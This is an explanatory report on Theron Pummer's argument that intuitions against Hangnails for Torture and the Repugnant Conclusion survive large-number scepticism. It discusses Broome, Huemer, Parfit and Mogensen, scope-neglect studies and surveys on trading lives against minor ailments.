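# Theron Pummer on whether moral intuitions about very large numbers can be trusted

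## Why would anyone distrust moral intuitions about very large numbers?

Large-number scepticism is the view that we should discount our moral intuitions about certain cases because we cannot adequately imagine the numbers in them. These cases, which this report calls large-number cases, compare a vast number of small goods or harms with fewer, much greater ones. Several philosophers had voiced this view in the decades before Theron Pummer named them Large Number Sceptics and argued against them in *Intuitions about large number cases* (2013). The article grew out of his doctoral dissertation at the University of California, San Diego, *The Ethics of Distribution* (2013), where he distinguishes several kinds of sceptic.

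Most of the dispute is about two cases. Hangnails for Torture is the claim that, however terrible the torture one person endures for two years or more, some number of very mild hangnail pains would be worse, other things equal. Each hangnail pain lasts one minute, and a different person feels each one. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit stated and named the second case, the Repugnant Conclusion, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things equal, even though everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Parfit pictured such a life as having nothing bad in it and very little good, only "muzak and potatoes".

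Many people feel sure that both claims are false. They think no number of hangnails could be worse than the torture, and no number of drab lives could be better than ten billion excellent ones. It is less clear how common this reaction is among the general public. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, reviewed surveys on similar trade-offs in health care. In one, researchers asked 42 university students how many people would have to be cured of a hand cyst that caused infrequent, minor pain to equal saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. About 40% answered that no number would. In another, with 827 people chosen to represent the US population, 40% would cure ten quadriplegics rather than any number of people with one paralysed foot, up to a million. Respondents had little time to think and often contradicted themselves, so the figures are rough, but they suggest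 that a substantial minority of people share the reaction.

Pummer asks whether these people have any reason to believe what seems true to them. As he uses the term, someone has an intuition when a proposition seems true to them. This differs from belief, since a proposition can still seem true to someone who has stopped believing it. An intuition is reliable if it gives the person who has it a reason to believe the proposition. This standard is modest, because a reliable intuition can still be mistaken, and stronger opposing reasons can outweigh it.

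### The total view and its arithmetic

Both cases depend on aggregation, the adding up of goods or harms across people so that many small ones can outweigh a few great ones. A principle of aggregation determines, for example, how many traffic delays are as bad as one early death. The simplest is the total view, on which the outcome with more total well-being is better, other things equal.

Anyone who holds the total view has to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let ten billion people have lives at a high level of well-being, q, and let n people have lives at a low level, b, that is still above zero. The totals are 10 billion × q and n × b. The second population is therefore better whenever

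n > 10 billion × (q / b).

If q is 1,000 times b, the larger population has more total well-being once it reaches ten trillion and one people. If q is a million times b, it needs just over ten quadrillion. Making the good lives better raises the number needed, but n can be any number, so the larger population can always be made large enough. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compares the larger population to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each, which could hold more milk than a few full bottles.

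Hangnails for Torture works the same way. Two years of torture contain about 1.05 million minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that a minute of torture is a billion times as bad as a minute of hangnail pain. The hangnails would then be worse in total than the torture once there were a little over a quadrillion minutes of them, or about two billion years.

The intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is false, if it is evidence at all, is evidence against the total view. Parfit thinks it also threatens the weaker claim that every life worth living makes the world in one way better, because the conclusion seems to follow from that claim too. Supporters of the total view can accept the conclusion and live with the discomfort, or they can try to explain the discomfort away, for example by appealing to large-number scepticism.

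### The sceptics' argument

Pummer sets the argument out in three numbered lines, with Hangnails for Torture as the example:

One argument for distrusting moral intuitions about very large numbers is that we cannot relevantly imagine such numbers. We would have to do so to have reliable intuitions about Hangnails for Torture, so, according to this argument, we cannot have reliable intuitions about that case.

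The word "relevantly" matters because anyone with a calculator can work out how many minutes there are in a billion years. The sceptics think we lack a feel for the quantity, of the sort most of us have for numbers under 1,000. Pummer explains in the dissertation that they would be satisfied if we could grasp even roughly how much bigger one population is than the other.

Sceptics also worry that these intuitions are biased in one direction. Someone comparing the torture with the hangnails grasps the difference in intensity well enough, but may picture only hundreds of years of hangnail pain when the case involves billions. They would then give the hangnails only a small fraction of their proper weight, while giving the torture its full weight. At worst, someone comparing the two populations thinks of each as "a very large number" of people and decides on quality of life alone. Some sceptics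 go further and suggest that Hangnails for Torture would seem true if we could imagine the numbers properly.

These doubts don't apply to every claim about large numbers. No sceptic objects to the claim that seven billion mild hangnail pains are worse than 100,000. We can infer it from the principle that more pains are worse, other things equal, without picturing either quantity. But that principle doesn't help us compare hangnail pains with torture, because the torture is far more intense and the hangnail pains are far more numerous, so other things are not equal. We have to judge whether the greater number makes up for the lower intensity, and premise (2) is about that judgement.

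### Broome and Huemer

The most quoted statement of this doubt is in John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004). Broome writes that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, because "these numbers are beyond intuition". He compares morality with bridge-building. Early builders could judge a log well by eye because they had long experience of wood and stone. When engineers began to span wide rivers with steel and concrete, judging by eye no longer worked, and they needed theory and calculation. The cables of a suspension bridge, for example, look too thin to hold it up. On this account, our moral intuitions come from dealing with the few people we meet in ordinary life, so we have no right to trust them about billions of people.

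Broome himself notes that a bridge built on bad calculations falls down, whereas nothing comparable exposes a bad moral theory. This is the weakest point in his comparison of moral theory with engineering. He concludes that we should be all the more careful with our theories, but a reader could equally conclude that we have less reason to defer to moral theory than to engineering theory. Broome also allows that "homely" intuition gives theory its starting point, so on his view we can still trust our judgements about small, familiar cases, and Pummer's reply relies on those judgements.

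Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) gives a more psychological explanation. Huemer accepts the total view and regards the Repugnant Conclusion as close to a proven theorem, so he needs to explain why it looks so wrong. He argues that past a certain size, all large quantities strike the imagination in much the same way. He tells the joke about a man at an astronomy lecture who panics on hearing that the sun will burn out in five billion years, then calms down when the lecturer repeats the figure, because he thought he had heard five million. Huemer thinks most of us would be hardly more pleased by the promise of a billion years of some pleasure than by a million, though we know the first is a thousand times longer.

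Huemer then applies this to the two populations. When we compare them, we judge by how we feel as we imagine each one. Those feelings depend strongly on how well the average person is doing but, above a fairly small population, hardly at all on how many people there are. Yet the dispute is about whether numbers alone can make the larger population better. We would expect our intuitions to be insensitive to the numbers whether or not the numbers mattered, so Huemer concludes that this insensitivity is no evidence either way. This is a better argument than the complaint that billions are hard to picture, because it does not assume that the total view is true.

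Huemer adds that people underestimate how large small quantities become when they compound. Most people guess that a sheet of paper one thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be under a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. This example is a little off the point, since folding doubles the thickness each time, while each extra life only adds to the total. His other example fits better: psychologists found that people were more willing to wear seatbelts when told the risk of injury over a lifetime of driving than when told the tiny risk per trip. Huemer also borrows an argument from Alastair Norcross, another of the philosophers on Pummer's list of sceptics. Few people want a drastically lower speed limit, even though it would save some lives. But someone who thinks one death worse than any number of mild headaches should presumably think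 it worse than any amount of inconvenience, and should therefore want the lower limit.

Two more of Huemer's suspicions do not concern the size of the numbers. We may be asking ourselves which world we would rather live in, rather than which world is better. We may also imagine a life barely worth living as slightly worse than it is, so that a life at +2 on some scale of well-being seems like a life at −1. A defence of our intuitions against large-number scepticism would not answer either suspicion.

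Pummer traces this distrust back to J.M.E. McTaggart, who in 1927 accepted a version of the Repugnant Conclusion within a single life. McTaggart held that a long enough life that is barely worth living at each moment would be better than a thousand excellent years. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Torbjörn Tännsjö (2020) suggests redescribing the choice so that the ten billion happy people are the last generation on Earth, who use up its resources, and the larger population is spread over millions of years of poor but worthwhile lives. The intuition, he says, "might well go away". But the new description also introduces the end of humanity, and a change of mind might be a reaction to that. According to Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton based their scepticism more on empirical evidence. Mogensen finds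 neither their arguments nor those of Broome and Huemer convincing.

Someone can distrust the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is false without accepting the conclusion. Tännsjö believes the conclusion, but grants that losing the feeling that it is false does not give anyone the feeling that it is true. Broome is even further from Huemer, writing in a later article, *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* (2025), that it is "not implausible to deny the Repugnant Conclusion", while noting that some versions of utilitarianism imply it. If the sceptics are right, they have removed one piece of evidence against the conclusion, but whether it is true still depends on the remaining arguments.

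### Three forms of scepticism

In the dissertation Pummer separates three positions that differ over what exactly we cannot imagine.

Pummer attributes the simple form of the argument to Greene, Huemer and Cureton. On this view, we cannot relevantly imagine very large numbers or quantities of anything, whether people, years of pain or degrees of pleasure, so we should give less weight to our intuitions about cases that require us to do so.

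Parfit accepts only a limited form of this distrust. He applies it to the utility monster, a creature that Robert Nozick invented as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster would get so much well-being from eating people that, if total well-being were all that mattered, we ought to feed everyone to it. Parfit answers that its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as that of anyone we know. The gap between its life and ours would be like the gap between ours and an oyster's, and we cannot imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way". By contrast, he thinks we can imagine the enormous population in the Repugnant Conclusion, because we know what a life barely worth living would be like and need only imagine that there are very many of them.

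Pummer suggests a reason for drawing the line there. Once we can imagine a thing, we can imagine any number of copies of it, but no number of copies of a mild pleasure amounts to one intense pleasure. If that is right, we can also imagine the hangnails, and even a monster whose pleasures are ordinary but go on for billions of years. We would fail only with differences in kind or intensity. This would hardly satisfy Huemer, who thinks we already imagine "that there would be very many" people in both populations, and that this leaves out how many more there are in one than in the other. When Parfit returned to the subject in 2016, he made a weaker claim about what we can imagine. He agreed that some people make mistakes about large numbers, for instance when they underestimate what natural selection can do in millions of years, but denied that this is why most of us resist the Repugnant Conclusion.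 Even if we cannot adequately imagine the numbers, he wrote, we understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better. That is surely true, but a sceptic can understand the belief too and still ask what reason anyone has to hold it.

The version of the argument that Pummer credits to Broome, partly from correspondence with him, depends on the logical form of the claim. To deny the Repugnant Conclusion is to say that "there is no number n such that n of these lives would be better than those ten billion", where a larger n always makes the first group better. We might need to imagine only one large enough number to reject such a claim by intuition, but to accept it by intuition we might have to check every value of n, which no finite mind can do. The argument requires that a larger n be better. If the n people were living in torment, adding more of them would only make things worse,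 so we could know that no large n would do without checking.

A sceptic of this kind can still accept an intuition about one specified number. If q is 1,000 times b, the total view implies that ten trillion and one drab lives are better than ten billion superb ones. Someone to whom that seems false is considering a single number, so the logical point about "every n" doesn't discredit their reaction. If the reaction is sound, the total view is wrong, although the Repugnant Conclusion could still be true of some larger population. A simple sceptic would reject the reaction because ten trillion is too many to imagine. Broome's passage in *Weighing Lives* also supports rejecting it, since he puts even tens of billions of people beyond intuition.

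## How does Pummer defend the intuition?

In the 2013 article, Pummer grants the sceptics' first premise, that we cannot relevantly imagine very large numbers, although he is not sure it is true. He then asks what we would think about Hangnails for Torture if we could imagine any number of hangnail pains. He argues that if we have good grounds for an answer, it can count as evidence even though we cannot imagine such numbers ourselves.

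The question makes sense only because he treats the limit on our imagination as a psychological one, or something similarly weak. He does not grant that imagining such numbers is logically impossible. There could be thinkers like us with a better imagination for large numbers, so we can ask how the case would seem to them. With his numbering, the argument runs:

(4) We are justified in thinking that Hangnails for Torture would seem false to us if we could relevantly imagine any number of hangnail pains.

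(5) If (4) is true, we have a reason to believe that Hangnails for Torture is false.

(6) So we have such a reason.

Pummer's defence of (5) starts from the sceptics' own reason for distrusting our intuitions, which is that we form them without a proper sense of the numbers. Intuitions formed with a proper sense of the numbers would not have that defect, and would give us a reason for belief. We never have those intuitions, but Pummer thinks we already have the reason if we are justified in believing what they would be. On his account, a justified belief about what a reliable detector of the truth would indicate is itself evidence, and a version of ourselves with a better imagination is such a detector. Similarly, a colour-blind shopper may have good evidence that a jumper would look green to people with normal sight. He then has a reason to believe that it is green, though it doesn't look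 green to him.

This step depends on Pummer's stated assumption that the intuitions are reliable apart from the trouble with large numbers. Being better at imagining large numbers would not correct any other fault in them.

Most of the article is about (4). The rival prediction, which Pummer numbers (7), is that with a better imagination we would find some number of hangnail pains worse than the torture. He expects many readers to find (4) more plausible straight away, and he points out that the sceptics have given no positive support for (7). He also thinks there is an argument for (4).

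### The Variable Claim and the Extrapolation Argument

Pummer draws his evidence from smaller cases that people can imagine. The Variable Claim is that two years of excruciating torture is worse than X years of mild hangnail pains lasting one minute each, other things equal. He sets X to 4, then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Four years contain about 2.1 million hangnail pains, and 128 years contain about 67 million. To many people who reject Hangnails for Torture, the torture seems worse at every value, and they are as sure of it at 128 years as at four.

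Sixty-seven million sounds like a number the sceptics say we cannot grasp, so Pummer explains how we can imagine it. A year contains about 525,000 minutes, and he thinks we can imagine having a mild hangnail for a year. He thinks we can also imagine 128 people. Someone who pictures 128 people each having hangnail pain for a year has pictured something at least as bad as 128 years of it, or about 67 million minutes, without picturing each minute separately.

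Pummer thinks we can do this for at least hundreds of people, and arguably for tens of thousands, since some football fans seem to have a decent feel for the size of a stadium crowd. If 50,000 people each had a year of hangnail pain, there would be about 26 billion one-minute pains. Broome might well deny that picturing the crowd amounts to grasping that number, but it is much harder to object to a case with 128 people.

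In Hangnails for Torture, each minute of pain belongs to a different person, whereas here each person has half a million of them. Pummer answers that this difference strengthens his case. Anyone who thinks the torture is worse when each of the others has a full year of hangnail pain should find that at least as plausible when each has a single minute, because a minute of irritation is hardly a burden on someone's life compared with the real burden of a year.

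We also have to be able to imagine the torture, so Pummer stipulates that it is the worst two years we can relevantly imagine, full of agony, terror and depression. This doesn't weaken his argument, because Hangnails for Torture is a claim about every torture of at least that length. A single torture that no number of hangnail pains could outweigh would make it false.

The Extrapolation Argument has two premises:

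(8) If the rival prediction (7) were true, we would become less confident in the Variable Claim as we imagined larger values of X.

(9) We do not become less confident.

Pummer concludes that (7) is false and (4) is true. To defend (8), he supposes that, with a better imagination, we would change our minds at some number of years, n. As X rose towards n, the hangnail pains would come closer to being worse than the torture. He expects that we would lose at least a little confidence along the way, even if n were very large. He defends (9) on the grounds that the Variable Claim seems just as plausible to him and many others at 128 as at 8. He does not discuss the possibility that a better imagination would leave us with no settled view.

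In the dissertation Pummer calls this reasoning "a kind of inductive generalization". We check the values of n we can imagine and project the pattern onto the rest. This is also his answer to Broome's point that nobody can check every value of n. In a footnote to the article he adds that testing even a few values would give some support to (4), but that the argument gets stronger as we test more.

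In the same footnote, Pummer says he sees no reason to believe that the Variable Claim would seem false only if X were infinite. If that were so, our confidence in the claim would stay steady for an uninteresting reason, since 128 is no closer to infinity than four is. But he doubts that people who accepted the claim for every finite X would reject it for an infinite one. Even if they would, that would not help supporters of the total view, who hold that some finite number of hangnail pains is enough.

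### People whose confidence falls

Some sceptics may reply that they do become slightly less confident as X grows. Pummer suspects that some of them are thinking instead that more hangnail pain is worse than less. He accepts this, but the total could keep getting worse without ever becoming worse than the torture, just as a number can keep rising without ever passing a fixed limit. He thinks that many people who distinguish the two thoughts will stay just as confident, from very small values of X up to the largest they can imagine. He also doubts that many of us become less sure that preventing the torture and murder of a child is better than giving L people one lick of a lollipop each, as L gets larger.

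This explanation will not fit everyone. Pummer claims only that if (9) is true of someone, that person has a reason to believe that Hangnails for Torture is false. He makes no claim about other people's reasons, and he says he is not arguing that those who lack these intuitions are "broken normative thermometers".

### The Counter Extrapolation Argument

Pummer considers how a sceptic might use the same method to support the opposite conclusion. The Second Variable Claim is that Y mild hangnail pains are worse than Z seconds of excruciating torture. It might seem true that 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, are worse than one second of torture, that 20,000 are worse than two seconds, and so on at the same ratio. The Counter Extrapolation Argument has two premises: (10) if (4) were true, we would lose confidence in the Second Variable Claim as Y and Z grew, and (11) we do not lose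 confidence. If both premises were true, a better imagination would make Hangnails for Torture seem true.

Ten thousand minutes is 600,000 seconds, so the hangnail pain always lasts 600,000 times as long as the torture. Pummer's examples stop at four seconds of torture, but at the same ratio, two years of torture correspond to 1.2 million years of hangnail pain.

| Torture | Hangnail pains at 10,000 per second | Total hangnail time |
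|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10,000 | about a week |
| 1 minute | 600,000 | about 1.1 years |
| 1 hour | 36 million | about 68 years |
| 1 day | 864 million | about 1,640 years |
| 30 days | 26 billion | about 49,000 years |
| 2 years | 631 billion | 1.2 million years |

Anyone who accepted the ratio in every row of the table would have to conclude that 1.2 million years of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that (11) is false, because many of us stop accepting the ratio early on. When the torture lasts for days, hours or even minutes, many people find it unclear or implausible that any number of hangnail pains would be worse.

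The table also supports his claim that we lose confidence well before the numbers become too large to imagine. An hour of torture corresponds to 68 people with a year of hangnail pain each, fewer than the Variable Claim involves at X = 128. Even 30 days of torture corresponds to only about as many people as would fill a stadium. A sceptic who accepts that we can imagine 128 people therefore cannot attribute the loss of confidence at one hour to the size of the numbers. Pummer says that our intuitions respond to more than the ratio, but he does not say what else they respond to. Perhaps an hour of unbroken torture seems far more than 3,600 times as bad as one second of it.

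Someone who had tested the ratio only up to four seconds might have found their confidence steady and wrongly predicted that it would stay that way. Steady confidence over a short range is therefore weak evidence, so Pummer has good reason to want many values of X. He could add that further testing exposed the mistake about the ratio, whereas confidence in the Variable Claim stays steady as far as he and others like him can test it. His more cautious reply is that the counterargument will at least not persuade people who share his intuitions.

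### The Repugnant Conclusion and the utility monster

In a comment on Pummer's Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy*, a reader suggested that people reject the Repugnant Conclusion because of scope neglect, the tendency for our valuation of a problem to change little as the number affected grows. Pummer replied that it is an open question whether scope neglect fully explains the reaction. He predicted that claims like the Repugnant Conclusion would still seem implausible to us without it, and said that the article gives reasons for this prediction.

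Pummer's dissertation applies a version of the argument to a choice between ten billion excellent lives and a larger population of lives barely worth living. He imagines the second population as twice, ten times and perhaps a hundred times the size of the first, or a trillion people. He reports no loss of confidence that the ten billion excellent lives are better. He argues that if we would prefer some still larger population once we could imagine it well enough, we would expect to feel at least some doubt at a trillion.

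These numbers are much larger than those in the hangnail case, and thinking of a stadium doesn't help us imagine a trillion people. Pummer claims that we can imagine one population being many times bigger than another. That may meet the sceptics' standard as he describes it, since they ask only for a rough sense of the difference. But it is a less secure starting point than 128 people with sore fingers, whom we can picture more or less directly.

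Joshua Greene had scaled the case down differently. If an excellent life is 1,000 times as good as a drab one, the total view ranks 1,001 drab lives above one excellent life, just as it ranks ten trillion and one drab lives above ten billion excellent ones. Greene thinks we resist the ranking less firmly in the small version, and suggests that this is partly because we are insensitive to the vast number of drab lives in the large one. Pummer attributes the difference to the number of excellent lives. He argues that the claim that no number of drab lives could outweigh the excellent ones is much less plausible when there is one excellent life than when there are ten billion. This is a fair reply, because Greene changed both populations, while Pummer keeps the excellent lives at ten billion and varies only the drab ones.

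Pummer is more hesitant about the utility monster, Nozick's creature that gains enormous well-being from eating people. If its pleasures are moderate but last for billions of years, he thinks the argument works much as it does for hangnails. The harder case is a monster whose pleasure is millions of times as intense as any we have felt. He tries imagining pleasures two, ten and perhaps a hundred times as intense as everyday ones, such as stroking a cat or a hot shower in winter. He remains just as confident that feeding everyone to the monster would be worse than giving everyone very large benefits.

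But he doubts that this test is relevant, because the monster's pleasure may differ in kind from any we know, and then imagining stronger versions of familiar pleasures would bring us no closer to imagining it. He thinks there probably is such a difference and that it is important. It removes one reason for predicting that we would not approve of feeding everyone to the monster if we could imagine its pleasure, but it doesn't show that we would approve. Pummer falls back on the claim that we can be confident the feast would be worse without knowing how intense the pleasure is. That may be right, but it is a weaker defence than the one he gives for hangnails, because he is no longer extrapolating from cases we can imagine.

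### The limits Pummer sets

Pummer can reach his conclusion without rejecting any of the sceptics' argument. Perhaps an intuition is about Hangnails for Torture only if we form it by directly imagining that case. Then the sceptics could be right that we have no reliable intuitions about it, but our reliable intuitions about 128 years of hangnail pain would still give us a reason to think that Hangnails for Torture is false. If these intuitions do count as being about the case, the sceptics' conclusion is false. Pummer leaves open whether they count, because they give us that reason either way.

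How much Pummer has shown depends on a distinction he draws in the dissertation between two ways an intuition can fail to justify a belief. Suppose it seems to Maude that the sun is shining, but it also seems to her that a neuroscientist is tampering with her brain to make it seem so. This undercuts her intuition, because it suggests that the intuition is no evidence about the weather, without suggesting that the sun isn't shining. A reason to think that the sun isn't shining would instead rebut her intuition. Large-number sceptics try to undercut intuitions, and Pummer's argument responds only to that attempt.

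Pummer says he has not addressed other objections to the intuition or weighed its support against the reasons for accepting Hangnails for Torture. In the abstract, he claims only "decent intuitive support" for the view that no number of hangnail pains would be worse than torture.

In the dissertation's last chapter, Pummer tentatively rejects the intuition he has defended. Hangnails for Torture and the Repugnant Conclusion both follow from a series of small trade-offs, each of which makes benefits slightly smaller but far more numerous. He argues that to reject every such trade-off, we would have to say that no gain in number could make up for even the slightest loss in size, which he calls absurd. Rejecting only some of them, he argues, would be arbitrary, since they all seem about equally plausible. He therefore thinks accepting the two conclusions is probably the least implausible option,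 though he acknowledges that he is relying on his own considered intuitions and that some people will not share them.

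## Does steady confidence show what Pummer needs it to show?

The Extrapolation Argument assumes that if a better imagination would eventually change our minds, our confidence that the torture is worse would fall as X, the number of years of hangnail pain, grew (8). It also assumes that our confidence does not fall (9). Supporters of the total view can agree with Pummer that the torture is worse at every value of X he tests, because they think the hangnail pain would become worse only at much larger values. Steady confidence between four years and 128 counts against them only if it should have started to fall by 128 years.

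### The distance to the break-even point

Suppose, for illustration, that people who could imagine any number would change their minds at 1.2 million years of hangnail pain, the total at a rate of 10,000 hangnail pains per second of torture. 128 years is about 0.01% of the way there, and a stadium of 50,000 people with a year of pain each is about 4%. If confidence fell in a straight line from 100% at the start to 50% at the break-even point, it would have dropped by about 0.005 percentage points at 128 years, which nobody would notice, and by only about two points at the stadium.

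The result is different if we measure the distance in doublings. Going from four years to 1.2 million takes about 18 doublings. The five doublings from four to 128 years cover about 27% of that distance, and the stadium is about 75% of the way. With the same straight-line fall, confidence would drop to about 86% at 128 years and 63% at the stadium. People would notice a fall that large, so if they reported none, that would be good evidence for Pummer.

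Using 1.2 million years is also generous to Pummer. He writes that it would seem to take billions or even trillions of years for the hangnail pains to be worse than the torture.

| Break-even point | 128 years, measured in years | Stadium, measured in years | 128 years, in doublings | Stadium, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million years | 0.01% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| 1 billion years | 0.00001% | 0.005% | 18% | 49% |
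| 1 trillion years | 0.00000001% | 0.000005% | 13% | 36% |

Pummer says we would "gradually lose confidence" as X got closer to the break-even point, but he doesn't say whether to measure closeness by difference or by ratio, and a great deal depends on which he means. If he means the difference in years, (8) might be true and still not help him, because the loss of confidence would be too small for anyone to detect.

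Some research suggests that people picture numbers in terms of ratios rather than differences. Voorhoeve reports that people perceive 10 as further from 20 than 90 is from 100. Kindergartners, and members of Amazonian tribes without formal education, place 3 in the middle of a line that runs from 0 to 10. But fourth-graders place it three-tenths of the way along, so education seems to lead people to picture numbers in terms of differences, and most readers of philosophy journals are highly educated.

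Even if confidence follows ratios, it can stay at its maximum until a comparison becomes fairly close, rather than falling steadily. A five-tonne elephant weighs as much as 250,000 mice of 20 grams each. Someone comparing them by feel would be equally certain that the elephant outweighs four mice and that it outweighs 128, although going from four to 128 covers nearly a third of the doublings between four and the break-even point. Pummer's best reply is to test larger values. Fifty thousand mice weigh a tonne, and someone who could picture them all might well begin to hesitate. But then his argument relies much more on the stadium example than on the example of 128 people, and a sceptic is far more likely to deny that we can imagine the stadium.

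### Scope neglect

Someone who ignored the number of hangnail pains would also be equally confident at four years and at 128. Premise (9) would be true of them, but we could infer nothing from it about what they would think if they could grasp the numbers.

People do sometimes ignore numbers in this way. Exxon paid for the best-known experiment on scope neglect after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much more their households would pay each year for wire-net covers over ponds of waste oil, in which migratory waterfowl were drowning. Each shopper received one of three versions at random, in which the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. About 400 people answered each version. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was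 $25 in all three groups. The mean figures come from an interview Mogensen gave to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit.

In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen argues that findings like this do not support the sceptics, and he gave some of his reasons in the interview. Each shopper also read that the birds at risk made up much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2% of the waterfowl population. If shoppers cared about that share, they were responding to small numbers that were not very different. Mogensen's main objection is that each shopper saw only one of the three numbers. He says the dramatic results come from such separate evaluation and don't appear when people can compare the options side by side. In cases like the Repugnant Conclusion, we consider both options together.

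This seems to help Pummer, since the same person considers every value of X in turn. But seeing the options together may help only because it lets people apply a rule. Anyone asked about 2,000 birds and then about 20,000 can work out that saving more birds is worth more money. The corresponding rule for hangnails is that more pain is worse than less. As Pummer stresses, we can't work out from that rule how any amount of hangnail pain compares with torture.

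The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* defends the view that some suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. It makes the related point that scope-neglect studies vary the number of victims of the same harm, so they have limited relevance to comparisons between very different intensities. That seems right, but it limits the support Pummer can draw from side-by-side comparisons as much as it limits the sceptics' use of the bird study.

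Mogensen also answers the sceptics' more anecdotal evidence. He thinks Huemer's joke about the dying sun depends on our attitude to the distant future, since most people care about the two dates equally or not at all. Without the delay, the same numbers feel very different. Mogensen would be far more worried to learn that a war between the United States and China would kill five billion people than that it would kill five million. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that five billion deaths would also give each of us a two-in-three chance of dying. Broome had attributed people's resistance to natural selection to their poor grasp of how much time it has had. Mogensen replies that critics from Lord Kelvin to modern creationists have argued about the age of the Earth, which would be pointless if they thought no amount of time could be enough. If he is right, Pummer may have conceded too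 much in granting that we cannot relevantly imagine very large numbers.

### Neglect of small numbers

Another study that Mogensen mentions is a bigger problem for Pummer than for the sceptics. Peter Diamond and colleagues found that people would pay about the same to protect one, two or three of 57 wilderness areas. If people can overlook the difference between one and three, this error is not limited to large numbers. Pummer needs his smaller cases to be free of it, because otherwise he has nothing reliable to extrapolate from.

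Wiblin defends this broader kind of scepticism, joking that by a "large number" he means two or more. In a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is receiving agonising electric shocks at a television station, and we can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people would rescue Jones however many viewers there were. Wiblin suspects that they picture one disappointed viewer and one man in agony, and that this picture doesn't change when the audience grows. Mogensen objects that, on this theory, people should see no more reason to save five lives than one. Wiblin answers that they can settle that case by reasoning, without picturing anybody. Mogensen allows that something like Wiblin's account might be true. He claims only that the case for large-number scepticism is "as yet inconclusive", because nobody knows how much people rely on mental pictures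 and how much on an abstract understanding of the numbers.

In Pummer's second test, the torture and the hangnail pains grow together, and our confidence falls. This doesn't establish that we take in the numbers, because someone who ignored the hangnails and noticed only the length of the torture would also stay confident when only the hangnail pains increased and lose confidence when both did.

The starting point of that test, 10,000 hangnail pains against one second of torture, is better evidence for him. Presumably few people would say that a single hangnail pain is worse than the torture, so those who think 10,000 are worse must be sensitive to the number of pains, at least somewhere between one and 10,000. This leaves open whether they would notice that they were approaching a break-even point a million years away.

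### What the surveys can settle

Survey respondents do not ignore numbers completely either. Many who would not trade lives for any number of minor ailments would trade lives for enough serious ones. The table below starts with the two surveys from Voorhoeve's review and adds the answers about more serious conditions. Voorhoeve criticised both surveys because the student sample was tiny and a paralysed foot is hardly a minor ailment.

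Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) tried to do better in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* They recruited a broadly representative sample of 446 people in the UK and kept 389. Most of those excluded had not ranked the three illnesses by severity as intended. Participants first chose between curing 100 people of a fatal illness and curing 100 people of a lesser one. Those who chose to cure the fatal illness then said how many cures of the lesser one would be equally worth funding, or that no number would be enough.

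| Respondents | Greater harm | "No number" for the milder condition | "No number" for the more serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 university students | Ten deaths from appendicitis | 40.5% (hand cyst) | 4.8% (brain tumour causing severe headaches) |
| 827 people in the US, asked about numbers up to a million | Ten cases of quadriplegia | 40% (one paralysed foot) | 7% (paraplegia) |
| 389 people in the UK | 100 deaths from an autoimmune disorder | 71% (nail disease) | 13% (paraplegia) |

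The British figure for nail disease is much higher than the earlier ones, perhaps because the condition is so mild. The figure for paraplegia is harder to interpret because 39% of participants gave saving 100 lives and curing 100 cases of paraplegia equal priority, so they never reached the follow-up question. Still, the intuition that no number of trivial harms could outweigh a terrible one is evidently common among non-philosophers.

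It is harder to say whether this reflects a mistake about numbers. According to Voorhoeve, the mistake would have to be that the felt importance of curing people keeps rising with their number but levels off towards a ceiling, which is higher for worse conditions. If saving ten lives felt more important than the ceiling for cysts but less than the ceiling for brain tumours, people would answer as the students did. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll had suggested something like the first part of this, that we value each extra life saved less than the one before.

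Voorhoeve finds that this explanation so far "lacks empirical support". He says the studies that Slovic and Västfjäll cite show instead that people care about what share of an endangered group they save. Research suggests that our untrained sense of number is roughly logarithmic, and a logarithm has no ceiling. Placing numbers on a line is also different from valuing people's lives.

The point about logarithms is weaker than it looks. Suppose that each doubling of the number of hangnail pains adds as much felt badness as one hangnail pain, and that the torture feels 1,000 times as bad as one. It would then take 2^999 hangnail pains, a number with 301 digits, to feel as bad as the torture. For someone with this sense of number, felt badness has no ceiling, but they would still be practically certain that no number of hangnail pains was enough. Going from four years of hangnail pains to 128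 would only raise the total from about 22 times as bad as one pain to about 27 times, so their confidence would hardly change.

Pummer would have to reply that our sense of number is accurate over the range he tests. That is plausible for educated adults thinking about 128 people. Someone who weighs the hangnails accurately should feel that they are 32 times as bad at 128 years as at four. But even then, if the break-even point is distant, the small cases bring us only a tiny part of the way to it.

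Voorhoeve's alternative explanation is that people compare what is at stake for one person with what is at stake for another, and set aside any claim that is trivial beside the greatest one. Their confidence would then stay steady because they think the numbers are irrelevant in such cases, not because they fail to grasp them. He suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Someone who compares people one to one might cure 1,000 moderate ailments rather than save one life, and a million minor ailments rather than the 1,000 moderate ones, yet save the life rather than cure the million minor ailments. Someone who felt a fixed value for each option could not choose this way.

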